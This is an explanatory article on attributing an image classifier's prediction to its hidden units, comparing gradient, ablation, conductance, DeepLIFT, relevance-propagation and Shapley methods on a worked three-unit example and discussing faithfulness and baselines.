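# Attributing a neural network's prediction to its intermediate features and comparing them with human recognition

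## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to features inside a network?

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each category in a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. A network computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the probabilities. Some of these track things that people have words for, such as fur or a floppy ear, while others track things that are harder to name.

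Attribution means dividing a prediction among the things that contributed to it. The familiar version divides it among the input pixels and displays the result as a heat map. Another version divides it among the intermediate numbers the network computes. For an image classified as "beagle", this gives a list of hidden features, each with a signed share of the prediction. Interpreting the list requires some knowledge of the intermediate numbers and a careful definition of "share".

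### One image through a classifier

ResNet-50 is a convenient example. It has 50 layers and takes a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels as input. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained networks of this design on 1.28 million pictures from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 categories.

The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 pixels high, 7 wide and 3 deep (one slice each for red, green and blue). The network slides each filter across the picture two pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the 147 products. After a rescaling step, a function called a ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the activation of one unit. All the units that share a filter make up a channel, so this layer has 64 channels of 112 × 112 units, or about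 800,000 activations.

Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. The grid shrinks and the channels multiply: 56 × 56 positions with 256 channels, then 28 × 28 with 512, 14 × 14 with 1,024, and at the end 7 × 7 with 2,048. The network then averages each of those 2,048 channels over its 49 positions. A final layer has one weight for every pairing of a channel with a category, and the weighted sum is the category's raw score, its logit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote out this step for networks that end in the same way. Leaving aside a constant term,

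$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the pooled activation of channel $k$, $w_k^c$ is its weight for category $c$, and $S_c$ is the logit. The softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that sum to one. A category's probability goes up when its logit rises and the others stay put.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer that cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token (768 numbers in the base model). A 224 × 224 picture gives 196 patch tokens. The network adds one token that belongs to no patch and computes the logits from that token's final state. In every layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information among all the tokens, so even in the first layer a patch can affect another in the opposite corner, whereas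 a convolutional filter combines only nearby positions. The network also has to learn nearly everything about which patches are next to each other. In this network, a unit is one of the 768 numbers at one token, and the closest equivalent of a channel is the same number across all tokens.

### Four questions about one channel

Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a blog post about a longer article of the same name, gives the example of a network that detects a floppy ear, which then raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". It sounds like a single fact. There are at least four questions in it, though, and each needs its own measurement:

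- What makes the channel respond?
- How strongly does it respond to this picture?
- How much does it contribute to this prediction?
- Do people use the same feature when they recognise a beagle?

To find out what makes a unit respond, a researcher needs many pictures but no prediction. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) collected the pictures that activated a unit most, worked out which region of each picture was responsible, and had people name what the regions had in common. Measuring how strongly a unit responds to one picture is easier, since the strength is just the activation, which anyone running the network can read off.

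A feature's contribution to a prediction is harder to measure than its activation, because it depends on everything the rest of the network does with that activation. A channel for grass texture may be very active on a photograph of a dog in a field and have almost no effect on the score for "beagle". Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested how well activation measures importance in a network trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 pictures, they switched off the ten most active channels one at a time and recorded the drop in the top category's logit. The correlation between activation and drop was 0.07, so activation was almost no guide to how much each of these channels mattered. The correlation across all channels might be higher, because including only the most active ones narrows the range of activations, which tends to lower a correlation.

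We can't learn from the network alone whether people use the same features to recognize things. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that the classifier GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. People surely notice floppy ears, but only an experiment with people could show whether they distinguish them this finely, or use them at all when naming a breed. The article also raises the possibility that a network may learn abstractions that look alien to us, for which the question would hardly make sense in words.

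### What drives a unit, and what the unit affects

In neuroscience, a unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it and, more loosely, the pattern there that drives it. Its projective field is what the unit affects in turn.

*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) uses "receptive field" for a unit's inputs in the layer just below and "effective receptive field" for the region of the original image. Here "receptive field" means the region of the image. By the paper's rule, each layer widens this region by its filter width minus one, times the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. In ResNet-50, the region is 7 pixels wide after the first layer and 11 after the pooling step that follows. By the last convolutional layer it is over 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, so units there can in principle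 respond to anything in it.

*Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) introduced the idea of a neuron's projective field, meaning its connections to later stages. Lehky and Sejnowski trained a small network to work out the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of cells in the visual cortex that physiologists commonly took for edge or bar detectors, and that nobody had linked with recovering shape from shading. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that it is difficult to deduce what a neuron is for from its receptive field alone, and that its projective field matters too.

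Physiologists have since measured projective fields directly. In *The projective field of retinal bipolar cells*, Asari and Meister stimulated single cells in the salamander retina while recording from many of the cells downstream. One cell's signal reached downstream cells of many types, over a surprisingly large distance, and the visual context changed the projection. Similarly, the effect of an activation in an artificial network depends on the input. A later ReLU that outputs zero passes no signal on, so the same activation can affect the prediction for one picture but not for another.

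Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, treat a unit's contribution as the combination of how the picture drives the unit and how the unit drives the output. This explains how a very active unit can lower the probability of a category. Its activation is never negative after a ReLU, but the weights that carry it onward can be.

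Suppose an image shows a beagle sitting beside a cat, and a last-layer channel for pointed ears has a pooled activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5 for "beagle". This channel lowers the beagle logit by 2. A channel for floppy ears has an activation of 2 and a weight of +1.5, so it raises the logit by 3. The pointed-ear channel is twice as active, but it lowers the score for "beagle". It probably also raises the logits of the cat categories, which would lower the probability of "beagle" further because the probabilities must sum to one.

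Melander and colleagues computed channel contributions in ResNet-50 for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, which a single total per channel hides. This tendency weakened with depth, so each later channel's contributions came closer to being all positive or all negative.

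### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

A heat map over pixels and a list of hidden contributions can come from the same numbers. In a network that ends like ResNet-50, a logit is a sum of 2,048 × 49 terms, one for each channel at each position. Adding up the channels at each position gives a 7 × 7 map. Zhou and colleagues call this a class activation map, and they stretch it over the picture to show which regions raised the score. Adding up the positions within each channel gives 2,048 contributions instead. The map keeps the location and loses the channel, and the list does the reverse. (Even the location is approximate, given how wide the receptive fields are by then.)

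A heat map can leave out most of the explanation. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, discuss a picture that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The heat map is brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. The map also isn't distinctive, because in their experience heat maps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

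When the same prediction was divided among hidden channels, one channel responded to red spots and one to black eyes, both on the head. Two others responded to dots on the torso, and one to elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The red-spot channel also responded to a streak of red in the tail feathers.

A channel's contribution to a prediction is measured, but its name is a person's interpretation. Achtibat and colleagues named channels "dots" and "black eyes" after looking at example pictures for each one, and they call these labels subjective. The labels also depend on which pictures are chosen. The usual practice is to show the pictures that activate a channel most, but they found that a picture can activate a channel strongly even when the channel is of little use to the prediction. They instead chose the pictures in which the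 channel was most relevant to the output. A hidden channel's contribution can therefore show what the evidence for a prediction is, provided that somebody has interpreted the channel correctly.

### Baselines, completeness and pathways

Attribution methods usually measure a prediction against a baseline, a reference input that is meant to carry no information, such as an all-black picture. They take the difference between the network's output for the real picture and its output for the baseline, and divide it among units inside the network. A unit's contribution is the signed part of that difference that a method assigns to it.

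An attribution also depends on which output it explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and argues that the field has never agreed which of these questions a heat map is meant to answer. A channel for fur might contribute a lot to the husky logit but nothing to the difference between the husky and Shih-tzu logits.

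An attribution method is complete if the contributions in a layer add up exactly to the difference from the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that their method is complete for any single hidden layer. Each layer's contributions account for the whole difference, so it makes no sense to add a contribution in layer 10 to one in layer 20. In ResNet-50, shortcut connections carry each block's input around the block and add it to the block's output. The contributions therefore add up to the full difference at the end of a block, but those in a layer inside the block leave out whatever the shortcut carries.

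Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the units. Suppose an output goes from 0 to 1 only when two units are both active. Attributing 0.5 to each unit satisfies completeness, and so does attributing 1 to one unit and 0 to the other. Because methods can agree on the total and disagree on every share, choosing between them requires other evidence.

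A hidden feature can also contribute to other hidden features. Achtibat and colleagues took a channel that they labelled "animal on branch", which was active when a network recognised a bee-eater, and traced its relevance down to channels in the layers below. Some of these related to the branch (horizontal wood, something brown and knobby) and others to colourful plumage. A pathway is a set of features in successive layers joined by such contributions. Their diagram shows only the two strongest features at each step and omits many weaker contributions.

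### Faithfulness and agreement with people

An attribution can be right about the network, and it can match the way people recognise the same thing. These are separate standards.

The first is faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a more practical definition for heat maps, which is that the map should pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. There is no known correct answer to check this against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful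 a method is for particular models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

They insist that human judgement has no place in the test. If people understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it, they wouldn't need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence that an explanation reflects how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

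Human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. Plausibility differs from agreement with human recognition, which requires that the features driving the network's prediction are also diagnostic for people, meaning that adding or removing them changes how well people recognise the category. For example, a heat map centred on a dog's face might convince everyone who sees it, even if they would recognise the breed just as well from its outline.

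A network can rely on different evidence from people and that evidence can still be good. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, includes cases where people attended to the players on a sports court while the model answered correctly using the court's surface and lines, according to the study's own attribution method. If that attribution is faithful, a heat map redrawn around the players would match human attention better but misrepresent the model. Like any other heat map, a record of human attention is also limited to location, so it shows that people attended to the players but not whether they used the clothes, the posture or the racket.

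## How is one hidden unit's contribution calculated?

### The last layer

The calculation is exact for a channel in the last layer of a network like ResNet-50. The logit is a weighted sum, so channel $k$ contributes $w_k^c F_k$ to it, as in the beagle example. If the channel's pooled activation on the baseline image is $F_k'$, its contribution relative to that baseline is $w_k^c (F_k - F_k')$.

Zhou and colleagues also ranked last-layer channels for each category by weight alone, and called the top-ranked channels the category's class-specific units. For "Lakeland terrier", these included channels that responded to dog faces and to body fur. In a scene-recognition network, the units for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

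The weight is how much the logit would rise if the channel's activation rose by one, and it is the same for every picture. The product of the weight and the activation is how much the channel contributed to the logit for a particular picture. For example, a fireplace channel has a large weight for "living room" but contributes nothing to that logit when the living room in the picture has no fireplace.

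A unit in an earlier layer has no single weight for a category. Its effect on the logit passes through later layers, where it depends on which ReLUs are active and on the other units' activations. Each method below calculates a substitute for the missing weight differently.

### An example with three units

It helps to have a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a single input $x$ feeds three hidden units, which determine the output $F$:

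$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = x,\qquad h_3 = 0.5x,\qquad F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\,1) - h_3$$

The minimum caps the joint effect of $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 1. (ReLUs can implement this cap, since $\min(a, 1) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$.) We can think of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as two floppy-ear detectors, either of which is enough to provide the maximum evidence for "beagle", and of $h_3$ as a pointed-ear detector that provides evidence against it.

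Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline be $x = 0$. The activations are then $(1, 1, 0.5)$ and the output is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. At the baseline, all the activations and the output are zero. So the difference to divide among the three units is 0.5.

The capped sum comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show where simple methods fail. The third unit is added here to show errors of sign and size too.

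### Activation, gradients and ablation

The simplest measure of importance is the unit's activation, which gives $(1, 1, 0.5)$. Using it amounts to assuming that every unit has the same positive effect on the output. The scores sum to 2.5, five times the difference to be explained, and $h_3$ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so this measure can never show evidence against a category.

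Gradient times activation replaces the missing weight with a slope:

$$h_j \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient $\partial F / \partial h_j$ is the rate at which the output changes when $h_j$ changes slightly and the other units in the layer stay fixed. In a linear last layer, the gradient equals the weight, so the method is exact. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain the method as a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the output changes linearly as the values go from their current levels to zero. This is reasonable for small changes, but the current values may be far from zero.

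In the example, $h_1 + h_2$ is 2, well above the cap, so a slight change in either unit doesn't affect the output and both slopes are zero. The slope for $h_3$ is −1. The contributions are therefore $(0, 0, -0.5)$, which sum to −0.5 even though the output rose by 0.5. This problem is called saturation. The output increases with the ear detectors only until their sum reaches the cap, and the method measures the slope above that point.

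Gradient times input can also greatly overstate a contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU that switches on only when its input exceeds 10. If the input is 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient times input is 10.1. The method assigns the remaining −10 to the bias, the constant that sets the threshold. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a similar example with a threshold of 1, but they place the input just below the threshold, where the slope is zero and the method correctly gives zero. The method overstates the contribution when the input is just above the threshold.

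Single-unit ablation doesn't use slopes. It sets one unit to its baseline activation $h_j'$, leaves the rest of the layer alone, and takes the fall in the output:

$$F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_j \text{ set to } h_j')$$

If we remove $h_1$, $h_2$ alone still reaches the cap, so the output stays at 0.5. The same happens if we remove $h_2$. Removing $h_3$ raises the output to 1, so its contribution is −0.5. The contributions are again $(0, 0, -0.5)$.

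The cause this time is redundancy, which is easy to confuse with saturation. Suppose we merged $h_1$ and $h_2$ into one unit with activation $2x$. The output would still be flat at $x = 1$, so gradient times activation would still give the merged unit zero. But ablating it would lower the output by 1, because no second detector could take over. Ablation measures whether removing a unit changes the output, given everything else in the layer. This is useful to know, but the effects of ablating single units don't add up to the prediction.

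Researchers "remove" a unit in different ways. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a filter's bias to minus infinity, so that its ReLU outputs zero everywhere. Others replace the unit's activation with its value on the baseline image, which need not be zero. Ablation requires a separate run of the network for every unit, while one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

### Internal influence

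One way around saturation is to measure the slope at many inputs and take the average. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call this average a unit's internal influence. They cut the network at a layer, so that $h$ is the part that turns an image into activations and $g$ is the part that turns activations into an output. The influence of unit $j$ is

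$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

where $P$ is a distribution of inputs that the researcher picks. If $P$ is a single image, the influence is just the gradient. If $P$ covers all the pictures of cats, the influence shows which units matter for cats in general. $P$ can also be spread evenly along the line from a baseline to an image, and this is the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues compared with their own method.

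With that version, the input in the example rises steadily from 0 to 1, and $h_1 + h_2$ reaches the cap when $x$ is 0.5. So the slope for each ear detector is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages to 0.5. The slope for $h_3$ is −1 throughout. Internal influence is $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$, which sums to zero.

The two ear detectors now have sensible values, but $h_3$ gets −1 even though it lowered the output by only 0.5. The formula leaves out how far each unit's activation moved. If we multiplied $h_3$ by ten and divided its outgoing weight by ten, the network would compute the same outputs, but the influence of $h_3$ would change from −1 to −0.1.

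The influence can also have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a unit that goes from 0 to −1 and an output that copies it. The output falls by 1, but the unit's influence is +1. A unit that follows a ReLU can't be negative, but the same error occurs if it is more active on the baseline than on the picture.

Leino and colleagues reply that influence and attribution are different quantities. They define attribution as the amount of the output that is due to a unit, and influence as how sensitive the output is to that unit. They see no reason why sensitivities should add up to anything. One of the axioms behind their formula is that an input's influence in a linear model is its coefficient. By that axiom, the influence of a last-layer channel is its weight, not its weight times its activation. They also point out that in game theory, one well-known index of voting power satisfies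 completeness and another doesn't, and the better choice depends on how independently the voters act.

Influence is the right measure for finding which unit would move the output most if adjusted, but it can't divide a prediction among units because it doesn't show how much of the output each one produced.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

The missing ingredient is the distance that each unit travels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had already put distance into a method for pixels, which they called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, so that the picture gradually brightens. The contribution of pixel $i$ is the distance it travels times its average slope along the way:

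$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These contributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the total change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, each pixel changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$, so the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change, and integrating each term in the sum gives one pixel's contribution. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by adding up slopes at 20 to 300 points, which Sundararajan and colleagues found enough to come within 5 per cent of it. They advise checking that the contributions add up to the total change and using more points if they don't.

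Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden units. They define the conductance of a unit as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. To separate out that part, they use the chain rule, which splits a pixel's effect on the output into its effects by way of each unit in a layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

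Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients, keeping only the term for unit $j$, and adding up over all the pixels gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. The conductances of all the units in the layer add up to $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$, which equals $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof requires every path from the pixels to the output to pass through the layer, so shortcut connections that bypass the layer break it.

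Computing this formula directly is slow because it requires the slope of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel value at every point on the path. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly, and they restricted their ablation study to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that most of this work is unnecessary. Since $x_i - x_i'$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ moves, the sum $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which all the pixels together move unit $j$. By the chain rule, that is simply $dh_j/d\alpha$. The pixels drop out:

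$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Conductance is integrated gradients with the hidden layer as the input, except that the integral is taken along the curve that the hidden activations follow as the picture brightens evenly, instead of along a straight line. Internal influence is the same integral without the factor $dh_j/d\alpha$.

To compute conductance, a researcher runs the network on a series of increasingly bright versions of the picture. At each step, one backward pass from the output gives the slope $\partial F/\partial h_j$ for every unit in the layer. The researcher multiplies each unit's slope by the change in its activation since the previous step, then adds these products over all the steps to get that unit's conductance.

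In the three-unit example, suppose the input rises in ten equal steps, and $h_1$ rises by 0.1 at each step. The output's slope with respect to $h_1$ is 1 for the first five steps and 0 for the last five, when the capped sum no longer rises, so $h_1$ contributes 0.5. So does $h_2$. The slope for $h_3$ is always −1 and its activation rises by 0.5 in total, so it contributes −0.5. The conductances $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ sum to 0.5, which equals the change in the output.

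Dhamdhere and colleagues explain saturation with an even smaller network, in which $y = 2x$ and the output is printed as $z = \max(y, 1)$. This must be a misprint for $\min(y, 1)$, because they describe the output at $x = 1$ as saturated at 1 with a slope of zero, while $\max(y, 1)$ would be 2 there and still rising. Their argument works with the minimum, since gradient times activation then gives $y$ a contribution of 0 and conductance gives it 1.

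### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by listing axioms that any attribution should satisfy. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to have a nonzero attribution if the image and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Plain gradients fail this because of saturation. Another, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. They also claimed that path methods, which integrate slopes along a path from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy four axioms, including implementation invariance and completeness.

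That claim turned out to be false. It rests on a theorem about dividing the cost of a project among the people who use it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that such costs never fall when demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall when an input rises. The theorem covers only paths on which each input moves in one direction, but for networks, paths on which an input reverses direction satisfy the four axioms too. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom, roughly that no input should have a negative attribution when raising inputs can never lower the output.

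This matters more for hidden units than for pixels. Each pixel changes in only one direction along a straight path, but a hidden unit can rise as the picture brightens and then fall again. Suppose the output is $h_1 h_2$. First $h_1$ rises to 1, then $h_2$ rises to 1, and then $h_1$ returns to 0. The output starts and ends at 0. The conductance of $h_2$ is +1 and that of $h_1$ is −1, although $h_1$ is inactive on both the baseline and the final image. These values have the correct total and describe what happened along the path, but they would puzzle anyone who had looked only at the endpoints. Dhamdhere and colleagues claim only that conductance is a natural method, not that it is the only reasonable one.

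### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, runs the network once on the image and once on the baseline (which they call the reference), ignoring inputs between the two. It records the difference in every unit's activation, then works backwards from the output using multipliers. A multiplier is a unit's contribution to some later value divided by the change in the unit's activation, so it is like a slope measured over the whole change from baseline to image.

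For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a function with a single input, such as a ReLU, the "rescale rule" sets the multiplier to the change in output over the change in input:

$$m = \frac{f(a) - f(a')}{a - a'}$$

A hidden unit's contribution is the change in its activation times its multiplier to the output. Multipliers combine across layers as gradients do: they are multiplied along each path from the unit to the output, and the products are added.

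In the example, $h_1 + h_2$ goes from 0 to 2 while the capped value goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier for the cap is 0.5. Each ear detector's activation changes by 1, so each contributes 0.5. The multiplier for $h_3$ is −1 and its activation changes by 0.5, so it contributes −0.5. DeepLIFT gives the same answer as conductance here without needing intermediate pictures. In a 2018 test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, while conductance with ten steps took 564 seconds.

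Conductance and DeepLIFT's rescale rule can give different results. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the rescale rule amounts to applying integrated gradients separately in each layer. The rule uses a new straight path for each layer, while conductance uses one straight path in the pixels and follows whatever curve that produces in the hidden layers. DeepLIFT's result can therefore depend on how a network splits its calculation into layers.

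Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks whose outputs are always equal:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, both networks output 1. Integrated gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. The rescale rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for one and $(2, -1)$ for the other. Both pairs sum to 1, so a completeness check can't detect this inconsistency.

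A hidden unit is part of the network's implementation, so its contribution has to depend on the implementation to some extent. A weaker requirement still makes sense, and Leino and colleagues state it as an axiom that a unit's score should depend only on how the input determines the unit and how the unit affects the output. Conductance meets this requirement, but DeepLIFT doesn't, because rearranging the later layers can change the scores it gives even if the effect of every unit stays the same.

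### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but in its basic form it has no baseline. It starts with the output itself, calls that the relevance of the output unit, and passes it down one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same in every layer. Their basic formula divides the relevance $R_k$ of a unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in:

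$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i h_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

A hidden unit's contribution is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units above it. If its input to a unit has the opposite sign from that unit's total input, its share of that unit's relevance changes sign.

Bach and colleagues point out that keeping the total constant doesn't determine how to divide it among the inputs. One of their counterexamples divides the output in proportion to the absolute value of each input's term. In the earlier beagle example, the pointed-ear channel contributed −2 to the logit and the floppy-ear channel +3. The absolute-value rule would divide the total of 1 into 0.4 for pointed ears and 0.6 for floppy ears. These shares add up correctly, but the pointed-ear channel's evidence against "beagle" now counts as evidence for it.

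Biases cause a further difficulty because part of the value of a unit with a bias doesn't come from any input. The simplest rule includes the bias in the denominator, so the bias absorbs its share of the relevance. Koenen and Wright note that, in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, this rule is equivalent to gradient times input, and the same holds for hidden units. The rule therefore has the same saturation problem. If we build the cap in the three-unit example out of a ReLU, the rule gives $(0, 0, -0.5)$ and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.

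Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, instead divide each bias equally among a unit's inputs and add a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. Ignoring that constant, their rule gives $(0.25, 0.25, 0)$ for the same network. These sum to the full 0.5, but the pointed-ear detector is assigned a contribution of zero because its half of the output's bias cancels its effect. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because a bias is the same for the image and the baseline, so it disappears from the difference.

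### Shapley values over units

Ablation assigned zero contribution to each of the two ear detectors because it removed each one while the other was present. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, instead averages a unit's effect over all the combinations of other units that could be present. The calculation starts with every unit in the layer at its baseline activation and switches the units to their actual activations one at a time. A unit's contribution is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over every possible order.

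In the example, $h_1$ comes before $h_2$ in half of the orders and raises the output by 1. In the other half, $h_2$ has already reached the cap, so $h_1$ adds nothing. On average, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each contribute 0.5. Adding $h_3$ lowers the output by 0.5 in every order.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the formula for a set $N$ of $d$ features, which here are the units of a layer:

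$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ are present, minus the output when none are. The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $j$ in a random order. Once $v$ is defined, this is the only formula with four properties: the contributions are complete, units with interchangeable effects have equal contributions, a unit that never changes the output has a contribution of zero, and each unit's contribution to a weighted sum of two outputs is the same weighted sum of its contributions to those outputs.

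Exact calculation is impractical for large layers because the number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Three units have 8 combinations, Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 units, and ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 channels. Sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate, but each order still requires about as many runs of the later layers as there are units. Many combinations also have half the layer responding to a picture and the other half to a black image, a mix that no real picture may be able to produce. Conductance, by contrast, uses only activations that some dimmed version of the picture produces.

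The table collects the answers for the three-unit example.

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Sum (should be 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Single-unit ablation | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Relevance propagation, simplest rule | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
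| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The agreement in the last three rows is partly coincidental. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the methods disagree. The output is the smaller of two values, $\min(h_1, h_2)$, with $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. On the straight path $h_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $h_1$. The rescale rule does the same. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, because neither value can raise the output without the other. Ablation gives 1 to each, because removing either one brings the output to zero. It therefore overcounts here, whereas it undercounted in the earlier example.

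Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first answer and the Shapley answer somewhat subjective, which seems right. There is a case for the first, because only $h_1$ was holding the output down, and for equal shares, because the output needed both. In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues prefer equal shares because the other answer hides the fact that both inputs are relevant. Their "RevealCancel" rule treats the positive and negative inputs to each nonlinearity separately and averages over the two orders of adding them. This is in effect a small Shapley calculation inside each unit, and here it gives 0.5 to each.

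### How the baseline changes the answer

The complete methods all divide up the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a baseline, so their results depend on the baseline chosen. In the three-unit example, suppose the baseline is $x = 0.5$ instead of 0. At this baseline the ear detectors together already reach the cap, and the output is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Moving to $x = 1$ lowers the output by 0.25. Conductance, DeepLIFT and Shapley values now all give $(0, 0, -0.25)$. The ear detectors had all the positive attribution for "beagle" when the baseline was 0, and now they have none, although the network, the input and the prediction are the same.

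Both answers are valid. The ears explain why the output is higher than it would be for a blank input, but not why it differs from the output for a half-strength input. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what you want to measure differences against. They used a blank background for handwritten digits and the typical frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the network's score for a baseline should be close to zero and that the baseline should contain no signal. The score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions would then reflect the peculiarities of that photograph. They acknowledge that an image of random noise also meets both requirements.

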